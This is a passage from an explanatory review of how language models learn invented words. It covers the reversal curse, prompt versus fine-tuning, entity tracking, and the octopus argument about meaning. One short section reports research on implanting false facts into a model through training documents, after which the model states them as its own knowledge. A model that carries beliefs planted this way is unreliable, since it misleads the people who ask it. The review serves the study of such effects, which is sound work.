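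"Japanese people" and "hardworking" was among the three lowest-scoring pairs for both Pythia and OLMo 3. The two families learned from different collections of text, but the mix of statements about this pair was very similar in both. *StereoTales* (2026) reports a similar overlap in stories written by 23 models from ten companies and labs. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, and 12 models linked Jewish characters to finance. The researchers think the likely source is training data and methods that the models share. That is a reasonable guess, but the overlap alone can't show whether the associations came from the text or from later training.

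Nadkarni and colleagues have causal evidence that training text contributes to gender bias about professions. They tested models on sentences like "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and measured how much better the models did when the pronoun matched the stereotype of the profession. They then took training documents that mentioned the professions on which a model was biased, swapped the "he"s and "she"s that fitted the stereotype, and retrained the model on them. The bias fell in both sizes of model, for both stereotypically male and stereotypically female professions. Changing which pronouns appeared in the same document as a profession was enough to reduce the bias, without finding and deleting statements that developers are men.

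Deleting generalizations about a group would therefore probably not stop a model from learning a stereotype, since individual examples and word associations would remain. Adding counterexamples may not be enough either. Mun and colleagues got the lowest overall scores with exception stories, but they cite research on people in which exceptions sometimes weaken a stereotype, sometimes have no effect and sometimes strengthen it. Denials are riskier still, because Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found in *Negation Neglect* that models trained further on documents that flag a claim as false come to treat it as true.

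Text that gives the circumstances looks more promising, as in the stories where a flood makes the valins poor or a prize makes them rich. The evidence is limited because it comes from a test with two categories, in which those stories made models more sensitive to strengthening contexts. But people also seem to care about the reason for an attribute. Psychologists have worried that generics such as "Boys like blue" lead children to believe that members of a group share an inborn nature. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, told 240 children aged four to nine generics about an invented social group. The children always concluded that the attributes were not accidental, but the four- and five-year-olds thought they came from upbringing. Older children chose between upbringing and inborn nature according to whether the attributes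 were cultural or biological.

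## Reading about a new thing and being trained on it

Mun and colleagues trained models on stories about valins and then tested them without the stories, while Brubaker and colleagues put everything their models could learn about Wugsville in the prompt. The two experiments used different facts, models and questions, so they can't show whether a model gets more from a sentence in its prompt or from the same sentence in its training text. To find that out, researchers have to give a model the same information both ways.

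### Practising on new words

Training can also make a model better at learning from its prompt. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of short exercises, a method they call Minnow. Each exercise has five sentences that use the same word, such as "ski", with a placeholder replacing that word. The model predicts all five sentences word by word. By the fifth, it has seen four examples of how people use the missing word, and it will predict that sentence better if it has worked out roughly what the word means.

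The same placeholder replaces every missing word, so it might stand for "ski" in one exercise and "lantern" in the next. The model therefore can't store any one word's meaning in the placeholder's vector. It can only do well across exercises by getting better at working out meanings from the sentences in each one.

Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch in this way on two collections of text. One had 5.8 million tokens of speech to children, with 7,790 words to practise on. The other had 7.8 million tokens from a wider mixture, including children's books and Wikipedia, with 15,821 words to practise on. A child hears roughly 3 to 12 million words a year, so each collection is about a year's worth of language.

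The researchers tested the models on words that were not in any exercise. They gave each model four sets of four sentences, one set for each new word, and checked which set made a further sentence most probable. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Model | Speech to children | Wider mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained with Minnow | 72% | 77% |
| Llama 3 8B, as released | 71% | 78% |
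| Llama 3 8B after Minnow training | 79% | 87% |

The small models did about as well as Llama 3, which had learned from far more text. But a model could pass this test by matching topics. For example, it could guess that a sentence about a snowy mountain probably belongs with the other sentences about snow, without working out what the missing word means.

In a stricter test, the model saw one example of a noun ("A ___ needs two people") and one of a verb ("She ___ at the group"), then had to choose which of the two words fit an unrelated sentence, such as "The colonel ___ us to a hotel." Llama 3 was right 64% of the time before the extra training and 83% after it, compared with 50% for guessing.

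Training Llama 3 with Minnow changed only the vectors for two special symbols, the placeholder and a marker between sentences. Those two vectors can't hold much knowledge about how words work, so the training probably helped Llama 3 use an ability it already had. Some of the gain may also come from the comparison, because the untrained Llama 3 was given "dax" in place of the placeholder and may have had associations with "dax" that misled it.

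The trained model could also write definitions. From one sentence, in which a collector examines an antique watch and disappoints the seller by calling it a "swiz", it defined the word as "a thing that is not genuine or authentic". The correct definition is "a deception or trick", so the model's version leaves out the intent to deceive. From four sentences about the Hittites, it wrote that they lived in the area of Turkey, which it had copied from the examples. In another attempt, it invented Hittite alchemists who popularised a symbol that is really Egyptian. "Swiz" and "Hittites" are real words that Llama 3 may already have learned, whereas the researchers kept the test words out of the small models' training text.

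Minnow improves how a model uses its prompt, but the model doesn't retain the new words. When the sentences about the watch aren't in the prompt, the placeholder no longer means "swiz".

### Training only the new word

A model can keep a new word only if its weights change. The smallest useful change is to train only a new vector for the word, as Misra and Kim did with "pilked". Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, did this with two nouns, "wug" and "wugs", in two models that process images as well as text. Each noun was a single new symbol, so the models couldn't tell from the "s" that "wugs" was plural.

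They trained the two vectors on 30 items. In one version, the wording of the sentences showed whether the noun was singular or plural, as in "The wugs shook their tails before running away." In the other, both nouns appeared in otherwise identical sentences, such as "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs", and only the picture showed whether there was one creature or several. The models were then tested on 2,800 pairs of sentences, in which they had to prefer "The tiny wug jumps" to "The tiny wug jump", with up to three other nouns between the subject and the verb.

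The models did better than chance in both versions, even with three nouns in between, but worse than they did with familiar nouns. During training, the vector for "wug" moved towards the vectors for singular nouns, and the vector for "wugs" moved towards those for plural nouns. In the version with pictures, the sentences around the two nouns were the same, so the models can't have learned the difference from which words appeared together.

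The researchers started the new vectors with values typical of nouns, so the models didn't have to learn that "wug" was a noun. They tested only grammatical number. Thirty items were enough to teach a model to write "the wugs jump", but the experiment doesn't show whether the vector also stored anything about what wugs look like.

### Following objects through a story

Facts about a thing can change from one sentence of a prompt to the next. In an invented example, Mia puts a kel in the box, moves it to the drawer, and then puts a rint in the box. The kel is now in the drawer, though the story mentions the box more recently.

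In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested models and 48 people on short stories in which a character tidies her room. The simplest stories had one object in one place, and the hardest had four objects in four places. In one task, people and models named an object's final place. In the other, people chose between two endings, and the researchers compared the probabilities that models assigned to each ending.

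People were right 75% of the time when naming the place and 79% when choosing an ending. They did worse as the stories got more complicated, falling from 87% to 65% on the first task. On the second task, the Pythia models' accuracy rose with size, from 53.5% with 70 million weights to 89.6% with 12 billion, and the model with 410 million did as well as people. Two models with about 70 billion weights were almost perfect on both tasks. People had at most 40 seconds to read each story and 15 to answer, so they would probably have done better with more time.

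Accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points when the objects had invented names such as "kel" and "rint", although the models assigned these stories far lower probabilities. So the models can't have been relying on knowledge of where people usually keep keys or postcards.

The smaller models may have had a shortcut in favoring words that had already appeared in the story. In several of the published examples, the wrong ending takes the object from a place the story never mentions, so this shortcut would often lead to the right choice. The larger models also succeeded when they had to name the place themselves, which the shortcut can't explain.

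These stories state every location outright. In COMPS, which confused even larger models, the prompt stated only that a wug was a robin, and the model had to supply the fact that robins fly. Keeping track of an unfamiliar thing seems easier when the model doesn't also have to work out what it is like.

### The same facts, in the prompt and in training

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) directly compared reading with training in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They wrote documents containing facts about nonsense words. Before seeing the documents, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash could only guess the answers to questions about them. The researchers either put the documents in the prompt and asked a question, or trained the model further on the documents (fine-tuning) and asked the question without them in the prompt.

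The simplest facts were 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Each appeared in ten training examples with different openings, like "Did you know that". The model then had to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". Another set had 69 syllogisms, in which two statements together imply a conclusion. For example, "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" imply that all troff are yomp.

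The richest set resembled an encyclopaedia, with 2,200 short articles about 110 categories. The researchers kept real-world facts but replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". A model that had learned that gruds are abmes and abmes are rony should conclude that gruds are rony.

Lampinen and colleagues also repeated a test by Lukas Berglund and colleagues, who named the failure to learn reversals the "reversal curse". Berglund's group invented celebrities and trained models on sentences about them, including one that identified Daphne Barrington as the director of "A Journey Through Time". When asked who directed it, the models failed.

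Gemini did better on all four sets with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. On the celebrities, it was nearly perfect with the prompt and scored close to zero after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of a training sentence, whatever the description. On the syllogisms, fine-tuning gave some improvement over guessing and the prompt gave much more. The prompt's advantage was smaller for the nonsense comparisons and the encyclopaedia.

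### One reversal, step by step

If the prompt contains the sentence "Dax are fiercer than fep", a model can infer that fep are meeker than dax by finding the sentence, swapping the two names and replacing "fiercer" with its opposite. This relies on stored knowledge from earlier training that "meeker" is the opposite of "fiercer".

After a model is fine-tuned on "dax are fiercer than fep", the sentence is no longer in its context, and only a change in its weights remains. Training has made "fiercer" more probable after "dax are" and "fep" more probable after "dax are fiercer than". But the model never had to predict anything after "fep are", or produce "dax" when given "fep", so its training did not prepare it for questions that start from fep.

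The associations it did learn could even mislead it. "Fiercer" appeared in the same sentence as "fep" ten times and "meeker" never did, so a model relying on association would rate "fep are fiercer than dax" as more likely, which contradicts the fact.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested this explanation by changing what models had to predict. Models that learned by predicting the next word scored close to zero on reversals in four sets of facts, including the nonsense comparisons. A model that learned by filling in hidden words got 60% of reversals right on the nonsense comparisons and 86% on the celebrities. Such a model sometimes has to fill the gap in "___ are fiercer than fep", which trains it to get from fep to dax. When the researchers never hid the first name, accuracy fell to zero.

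Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. A model's internal activity for a fact was very different from its activity for the reverse. The researchers also found no consistent relation between the two patterns of activity that the model could have used as a general rule for reversing facts, though they only looked for simple, linear relations.

### Limits on the prompt's advantage

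Fine-tuning did produce some correct reversals in the encyclopaedia. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other facts in the text helped. A model trained on "birds include eagles" hasn't been trained to produce "eagles are a type of bird", but if the text also mentions that eagles have wings, the model can use that to infer that they are birds.

The prompt hardly helped on the questions most like "a wug is a dog". For these, the articles gave only one fact about a category, which broader category it belongs to, and the model had to infer the rest. This is property inheritance, except that both categories have nonsense names and the facts about the broader one are scattered over many articles.

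Gemini was much worse at using the facts in its prompt when the researchers gave the celebrities nonsense names. The comparison with femp and glon may therefore understate the prompt's advantage for things with ordinary names.

The results depend on model size too. A smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, with 8 billion weights, did worse on some questions, including syllogisms, when the information was in its prompt than after fine-tuning on it. Small models can also fail to reverse a fact in the prompt. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt states that the son of Michael is John and the model must complete "The father of John is". Lampinen and colleagues tested only Gemini models, but other groups had already found each part of the pattern, failure after fine-tuning and success with the prompt, in several other models.

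### Writing the conclusions into the training text

Gemini could draw the conclusions when the facts were in its prompt, so Lampinen and colleagues had a model write those conclusions down and added them to the training text. In one version, the model got a single sentence and wrote rephrasings and reversals of it. In another, it got all the training documents at once and wrote what followed from one of them given the others. Gemini did much better after fine-tuning on the expanded text, and on many of the encyclopaedia questions it did better than when the facts were in its prompt.

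The original facts already imply everything in the added text. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to what the psychologist Tania Lombrozo calls "learning by thinking", in which people learn something new by working through what they already know.

With this remedy, the fine-tuned model may only be repeating a sentence it has learned, for example if a model writes "fep are meeker than dax" into the training text and the test then asks about fep and dax. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) tested for this on the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They trained the model on a second invented encyclopaedia without adding any conclusions to it. On that one, a model that had practised on the expanded version of the first did no better than a model with ordinary fine-tuning, so it had learned the added conclusions without getting better at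 drawing new ones.

Chaudhry and colleagues had more success with a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They rewarded it for correct answers on the first encyclopaedia, and it also improved on the second. On syllogisms in the first, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. It can write down that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, then combine the two as if they had been in the prompt from the start.

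Strict reversals, where no other fact leads to the answer, remained hard. One question was who had swum with the Kraken. The model listed people it remembered, including an architect and a hoverboard racer, and rejected each because the description didn't fit. This only requires remembering facts in the direction it learned them, from name to description. Many people do something similar when asked which letter comes before Q, starting from an earlier letter. The method fails if the model never recalls the right name or misremembers a description, and the model did much worse than one with the facts in its prompt.

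### Are the names tied to the same thing?

A person who learns that Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone can recall this fact from either name. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that language models don't do this because they fail to connect their different representations of the same person. A model represents Mary Stone one way in its early layers, when it processes her name, and another way in its late layers, when it is about to produce her name. If the two representations aren't connected, what the model learns about her through one doesn't carry over to the other.

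They also suspect that similar names produce overlapping activity in the model, so training it on a fact about one person also changes what it has stored about people with similar names.

To test this, Wang and Sun trained small models from scratch on invented facts. When each person had a single symbol of their own, the models learned to reverse facts, scoring between 0.81 and 0.98. The score is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer, so a model that always ranks it first scores 1 and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. When each person had a two-part name, like a first name and a surname, whose parts also appeared in other people's names, the models got no reversals right.

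Wang and Sun then redesigned the model to predict a representation of the person instead of the words of the name. It could then reverse facts, but it got worse as more people shared each part of a name. This is good evidence that binding matters, but the researchers had to decide in advance where in the model the representations of people would be, so the redesign isn't yet a method for ordinary text.

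Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, made a much simpler change. They added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training text. These sentences give no information about who is married to whom, but a model with 1 billion weights then got 50% of reversals right, up from almost none. So learning to predict the next word doesn't inevitably cause the failure.

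Part of the benefit might come from practice at producing "Alice", but practice alone doesn't seem to be enough. Chaudhry and colleagues trained their model to produce the invented celebrities' names at random, and it still couldn't name a celebrity from a description without reasoning first.

### Remembering the sentence itself

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, based on how animals remember. In experiments dating back to 1929, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were later hungry, they ran straight to the food. They had learned where the food was before they needed it, which psychologists call latent learning.

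Lampinen and colleagues argue that training a network's weights mostly teaches it what it needs for the task at hand. They illustrate this with the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle". Suppose a model has learned that fact, and only that fact, about the two men:

| Is the sentence in the prompt? | Question | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Who did Plato teach? | Right |
| No | Who did Plato teach? | Right |
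| Yes | Who taught Aristotle? | Right |
| No | Who taught Aristotle? | Usually wrong |

The second row shows that the model has stored the fact, and the third row shows that it can reverse the fact. It fails only when it has to recall the fact and reverse it.

The researchers confirmed this pattern with a small model trained on 20,000 invented facts and the reversals of 19,800 of them. The model could reverse a new fact in its prompt, but it got almost none of the 200 missing reversals right from memory. It did very well when the prompt included the original training sentence along with some irrelevant ones.

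People have two kinds of memory that might do this together. According to a long-standing theory in neuroscience, the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, quickly stores particular experiences, while the outer layer of the brain slowly builds up general knowledge. Rats with a damaged hippocampus fail some tests of latent learning but pass others. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that recalling an experience makes it possible to draw conclusions from it that nobody had in mind at the time.

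This may be why a dinner guest who remembers a conversation about an unfamiliar cheese can later use what she heard in a new way. If she remembers the host saying that the cheese was made from goat's milk, she can warn a friend who hates goat's milk, even though nobody at dinner mentioned the friend. A fine-tuned model has no record of the conversation to go back to, only whatever changes the words made to its weights.

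The experiment gave the model more help than memory usually does, because the researchers chose the right sentence for it. Finding the right memory among thousands is a hard problem. The model also needed training on documents that stated a fact in both directions. When these were removed from its training text, it got only about 12% of the reversals right, even with the original sentence in the prompt.

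### Whose fact is it?

The two ways of learning also differ in how a model presents what it has learned. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, gave false facts to Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the model went along with a false fact in the prompt, it almost always mentioned that the fact came from the prompt. After training on thousands of documents that assumed the fact was true, it usually stated the fact as its own knowledge. So someone who asks a chatbot about wugs would probably find out where an answer came from if the source was in the prompt, but not if it was in the training text.

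## The argument that text alone cannot give meaning

Some linguists would say that none of these experiments show a text-only model learning what a word means, however well it answers questions about wugs. Bender and Koller (2020) make the best-known argument for this view in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding).

Bender and Koller use "form" for any observable piece of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as the relation between a form and the speaker's communicative intent, which is what the speaker uses the form to communicate. When someone says "Open the window!", their intent concerns a real window, and a listener understands the sentence by working out that intent from the form.

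### The octopus on the cable

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at finding patterns and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It might notice that "coconut" and "mango" turn up in similar messages. But it has never seen either fruit, so it couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of objects.

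One day the octopus cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that a lot. A is satisfied because she assumes the writer means something by it. Then a bear chases A, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't understand what she is talking about, and A would find this out if the bear didn't eat her first.

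The argument behind the story has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning is a relation between forms and something outside language.
2. Training on text supplies only forms.
3. A learner who has only one side of a relation can't work out the other side.
4. So training on text can't teach meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two plainer cases. In the first, a model trains on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any example of what a program does when it runs, and then has to run one. In the second, a model trains on English text and separate photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They agree that these tests are unfair because the training data lack what the model would need, and say that this is their point.

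The argument covers only systems that have learned solely by predicting text. Bender and Koller exempt models trained on captioned photographs, or on sentences that people have labelled with how they relate to one another. That exempts today's leading chatbots, which have learned from images and from people's judgments. Bender and Koller call what text-only models learn "a potentially useful, but incomplete" reflection of meaning.

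### Would the octopus get caught?

Bender and Koller also predict that the octopus's shallow understanding would show as soon as the questions got more complicated, according to the summary in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024). Bender and Koller put the question about the bear to GPT-2, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!"

This prediction now looks wrong, since current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Their later training may explain some of this, but the example also has a flaw. A is holding the sticks and knows what the word "stick" refers to, so the octopus only has to send her good instructions. A learner that had read enough about sticks, rope and bears could do that without being able to recognise any of them.

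Bender and Koller argued that more text would not help, because people constantly think of new things to say and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that all a learner can do with text is memorise replies, but models that draw correct conclusions about invented animals are doing something else.

Bender remains sceptical, writing in *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) that researchers have treated huge datasets and collections of varied tests as signs of generality, and that this has led to unsupported claims about "natural language understanding".

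### Does meaning have to reach outside language?

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reject the premise that meaning is a link to something outside language. "Justice" and "wit" have meaning but don't name any object. People can also think about things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion, or that can't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine.

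Piantadosi and Hill's best example is the postage stamp. Stamps could be made of clear glass, be bigger than a house, or exist only online. Intelligent ants might use a scent as a stamp. People know the word without having considered all these cases, so its meaning can't be a list of the things it applies to. Piantadosi and Hill think the meaning is mostly the stamp's role among other concepts: people pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver the letter. Philosophers call this view conceptual role theory. Text is full of evidence about such roles, because people with these concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare learning the roles from text to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon.

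The examples of "justice" and imaginary accordions weaken Bender and Koller's argument less than they seem to, because it allows communicative intents to be about abstract or hypothetical worlds. The postage stamp example is harder to answer. Most of what a person knows about stamps is how they relate to letters, money and delivery, and a text-only model can learn that. But Piantadosi and Hill concede that the octopus lacks some aspects of the concepts it has learned, such as what a coconut looks like. They treat reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for, as an optional part of a word's meaning.

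Both sides agree that the octopus knows how coconuts relate to other things but can't recognise one. They disagree about whether to call that relational knowledge "meaning". *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) points out that Bender and Koller's definition alone rules out understanding in a system that handles only forms. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) says that text is obviously enough if "understanding" means structural knowledge, and obviously not if it means being able to act in the world. It also objects that an octopus that joins a conversation because it is lonely must already know something about communication.

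*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that about half of the language-processing researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The paper also describes Ellie Pavlick's view that people should settle the question by studying what is inside the models, not by thought experiments alone.

### Words that come with a history

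In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen object to the premise that text is only form. They ask the reader to imagine ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", just as a friend, Luke, texts the same sentence. The tracks mean nothing, but Luke's message is a false claim about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this.

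Suppose the only sentence Luke has read about Peano was wrong, and his one substantial belief about Peano is actually true of Gödel. His word "Peano" still refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this with externalism, the view that a word refers to something because of the history of its use in a community, whatever the speaker believes. Similarly, many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", they have said something false about beeches.

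The text that a language model learns from has this kind of history too, because people who wrote "Peano" were using a name that traces back to the man. So Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model's "Peano" may refer to him even though the model, like Luke, has had no contact with him. Whether it does depends on whether the model counts as a member of the community that uses the name, which they leave open.

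A likely objection is that a speaker has to intend to use the word as others do, and that a model has no intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that small children refer to things without any clear idea of a language community. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) accepts externalism but still argues that speakers' intentions help determine what words refer to.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model may not have learned much. Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. Mandelkern and Linzen say they are asking a different question from Bender and Koller, who ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and things. A model's sentences could be about coconuts even if the model couldn't tell which objects are coconuts.

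Externalism is also a problem for Piantadosi and Hill's claim that having the right relations among concepts lets a person determine what a word refers to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers, which people there call "water", has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets would have connected "water" with rain, thirst and rivers in the same way, but they would have used the word for different liquids.

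### What a learner can work out from text

The remaining premise is that nobody can work out one side of a relation from the other. Bender and Koller noticed a possible exception in the short tests programmers write to check their code. With a test such as "assert x == 3", the programmer states that two expressions have the same value. Bender and Koller replied that a learner able to interpret these tests has more than form to learn from.

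Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, analyzed mathematically what a hypothetical learner could work out by repeatedly asking whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. The learner must then represent each expression so that it can tell, without asking again, which expressions are equal in which contexts.

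The learner can always succeed if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. Arithmetic is like this, because 2+6 is 8 in any sum. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and labels each expression with the first string that has the same value. Both "2+6" and "5+3" get the label "8", so the learner knows they are equal.

If an expression's value can change with its context, as the values of "x" in a program and "she" in English do, the learner may fail. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues proved this with a family of languages that each have a secret number, which may be infinite. The programs in each language check whether some other number is smaller than the secret one. Suppose the learner has asked about numbers up to 1,000, and all of them were smaller. The secret number could be 1,001 or infinite. However many questions the learner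 asks before it stops, it can't tell whether the secret number is infinite or just larger than every number it has tried, so it will get some larger number wrong in at least one of the languages.

This gives the octopus argument only limited support. The proof requires the learner to always be right, for numbers of any size. In a footnote, the researchers note that if there is a largest number that anyone uses, the learner can find the secret number by repeatedly halving the range. With a maximum of a million, that takes about 20 questions. They say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code. Even a successful learner only knows which expressions match. It could know that "2+6" and "8" are equal without connecting either to eight of anything.

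Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, tested this on real networks. They trained small models on equations between logical formulas, such as "(true and false) = (false or false)". They also trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's vectors whether two new formulas had the same value. With a model of the GPT-2 design, the classifier was right 98.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers changed the language so that the value of some expressions depended on what surrounded them, accuracy fell to 79.9%, so context made learning harder but not impossible.

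The models learned only if the training text also contained equations with the same formula on both sides. Like "The name of Alice is Alice", these equations look empty but were useful. Without them, the classifier did no better than guessing.

Ordinary text contains few equations, but it has another helpful regularity, which is that people mostly say what they believe. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, start with an artificial speaker who picks true sentences at random and may repeat them. For that speaker, sentence *x* entails sentence *y* exactly when

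$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

that is, when saying *x* and then *y* is as probable as saying *x* twice. Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, and the speaker chooses among "John exists", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats". All three are true only if he has two cats. "John has two cats. John has a cat." then has a probability of 1/27, and so does "John has two cats" said twice, so having two cats entails having a cat. In the other direction the probabilities differ: "John has a cat. John has two cats." has a probability of 1/27, but "John has a cat" said twice has a probability of about 1/8. So a learner who knew only these probabilities could tell which sentence entails which.

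Real speakers avoid repeating themselves. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen proved that, for speakers who try to be informative and brief, *x* entails *y* roughly if *y* is as redundant after *x* as it is after itself. For example, once someone has said that wugs are leafy vegetables, adding that wugs are vegetables is as redundant as saying twice that wugs are vegetables.

These results apply to a perfect model of ideal speakers. A learner that only counted sentences would need about 10 billion of them to test entailment between four-word sentences, roughly as many as GPT-3 learned from. For ten-word sentences, it would need ten million times as many. A neural network can estimate the probability of sentences it was never trained on, but the researchers doubted that the models of 2022 did so accurately enough. Still, the proof shows that Bender and Koller went too far when they called it "hopeless"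 to reconstruct what speakers mean from forms alone. Probabilities can reveal how sentences relate to one another, although they don't reveal which animals the word "cat" refers to.

### Knowing about wugs and recognising one

Suppose that a text-only model and a sighted person both hear "Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes", and both conclude that wugs are leafy vegetables. Someone then takes them to a market:

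| Task | Text-only model | Sighted person |
|---|---|---|
| Infer that people probably eat wugs' leaves | Can | Can |
| See that a carrot isn't a wug | Can't | Can |
| Pick out the wugs from several unfamiliar leafy vegetables | Can't | Can't |

The person couldn't recognise a wug either, just as many people who talk about beeches can't recognise a beech. The person does better with the carrot, but only because they have seen spinach and cabbage before. The model hasn't missed anything in the sentence about wugs, but it lacks a link between sight and the familiar words "leafy" and "vegetable".

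A person can get such a link without sight. A blind person could reject the carrot by touch, and blind adults know a good deal about how things look from what other people tell them. The psychologist Stevan Harnad, whom Bender and Koller cite, pointed out that someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a Chinese dictionary. But a person who hears about wugs already understands the words around "wug", so the octopus argument is weaker for one new word than for a learner's whole vocabulary.

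An invented word has no history that could help the person here. A reader who has just come across "ndang", the Bambara lute, can use the word to refer to real instruments through the people who play them. "Wug" doesn't refer to any plant, whether a person or a model uses it.

The link to the world that a text-only model lacks may also be fairly small. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that vectors one system learned from text closely match vectors another learned from images after a simple linear transformation, and takes this as evidence that text alone can contain implicit grounding. A learner given the separate text and photographs in Bender and Koller's example might therefore be able to match the two by their structure. But researchers usually need some matching pairs of words and pictures to find the transformation, and the octopus has none. Piantadosi and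 Hill mention that programs have matched the vocabularies of two languages without any initial translations. Matching words with pictures this way is probably harder, because pictures don't come divided into words.

Unlike a text-only model, a person can close the gap by asking the speaker to point out a wug, and will then probably recognise the next one.

### Rules for languages that nobody speaks

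In 2021, Bender and three colleagues described language models as "stochastic parrots". People now use the phrase for several claims, some stronger than anything in the octopus argument. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues tested the strong claim that superficial patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together, can fully explain everything a model writes (*LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, 2026).

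The researchers gave models written rules for invented languages, without examples, and chose the rules so that correct answers would look very different from ordinary text. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, counting Qwen3 with and without written reasoning as two models. Each of the five models wrote 50 answers for every rule.

In one set of tasks, the researchers used pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as "qw" and "jx". One prompt asked for an ordinary story. Another listed the rare pairs but still asked for an ordinary story. The last described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. They then measured what share of all the letter pairs in each story were rare ones. These are the medians, after the researchers had removed text that wasn't part of the story:

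| Prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3 with reasoning | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary story, with the pairs listed | 0.2% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Story in the new language | 57% | 63% | 71% |

If models only repeated symbols from the prompt, the last two rows would be similar. The prompts also differed in other ways, but the gap is very large.

In another set, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb, marked with "-qw", to every verb. When the instructions also said that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning to the first, all five models chose less similar verbs. This is harder to do by following patterns in ordinary text, where verbs that appear close together are usually related.

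The hardest tasks were translations between two invented systems, with 15 or more rules at once. For example, "-qw" marked the past tense in one system and the future in the other, so a model that copied the ending would change the meaning. All the models came closer to the right answer than random strings did, but a model could do that by copying pieces of the prompt. The other translation task was a better test, since the correct answer had no characters in common with the prompt. On a measure of overlap with the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 0. Qwen3 sometimes got the translation exactly right.

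Those exact translations are good evidence against the strong claim, because it is hard to see how common patterns of symbols could have produced them. The researchers also searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from the prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. But Llama 3, the only one of the models that had learned almost purely by predicting text, gave the weakest results. In the stories, its use of rare letter pairs didn't differ reliably between the prompt that only listed them and the one that asked for the new language. So the experiment is stronger evidence about models with further training than about the kind of model Bender and Koller had in mind.

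Zimmerman and colleagues claim only that some models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction even when familiar patterns favor a different response. They studied what the models wrote, not how the models produced it, and they don't claim that the models understand language as people do.

The study also neither strengthens nor weakens the octopus argument. Every rule relates symbols to other symbols, and a model can apply such a rule without knowing what any of the symbols stand for. If A telegraphed the rules of a secret code to the octopus, the octopus might learn to encode "coconut" perfectly and still not recognize a coconut.
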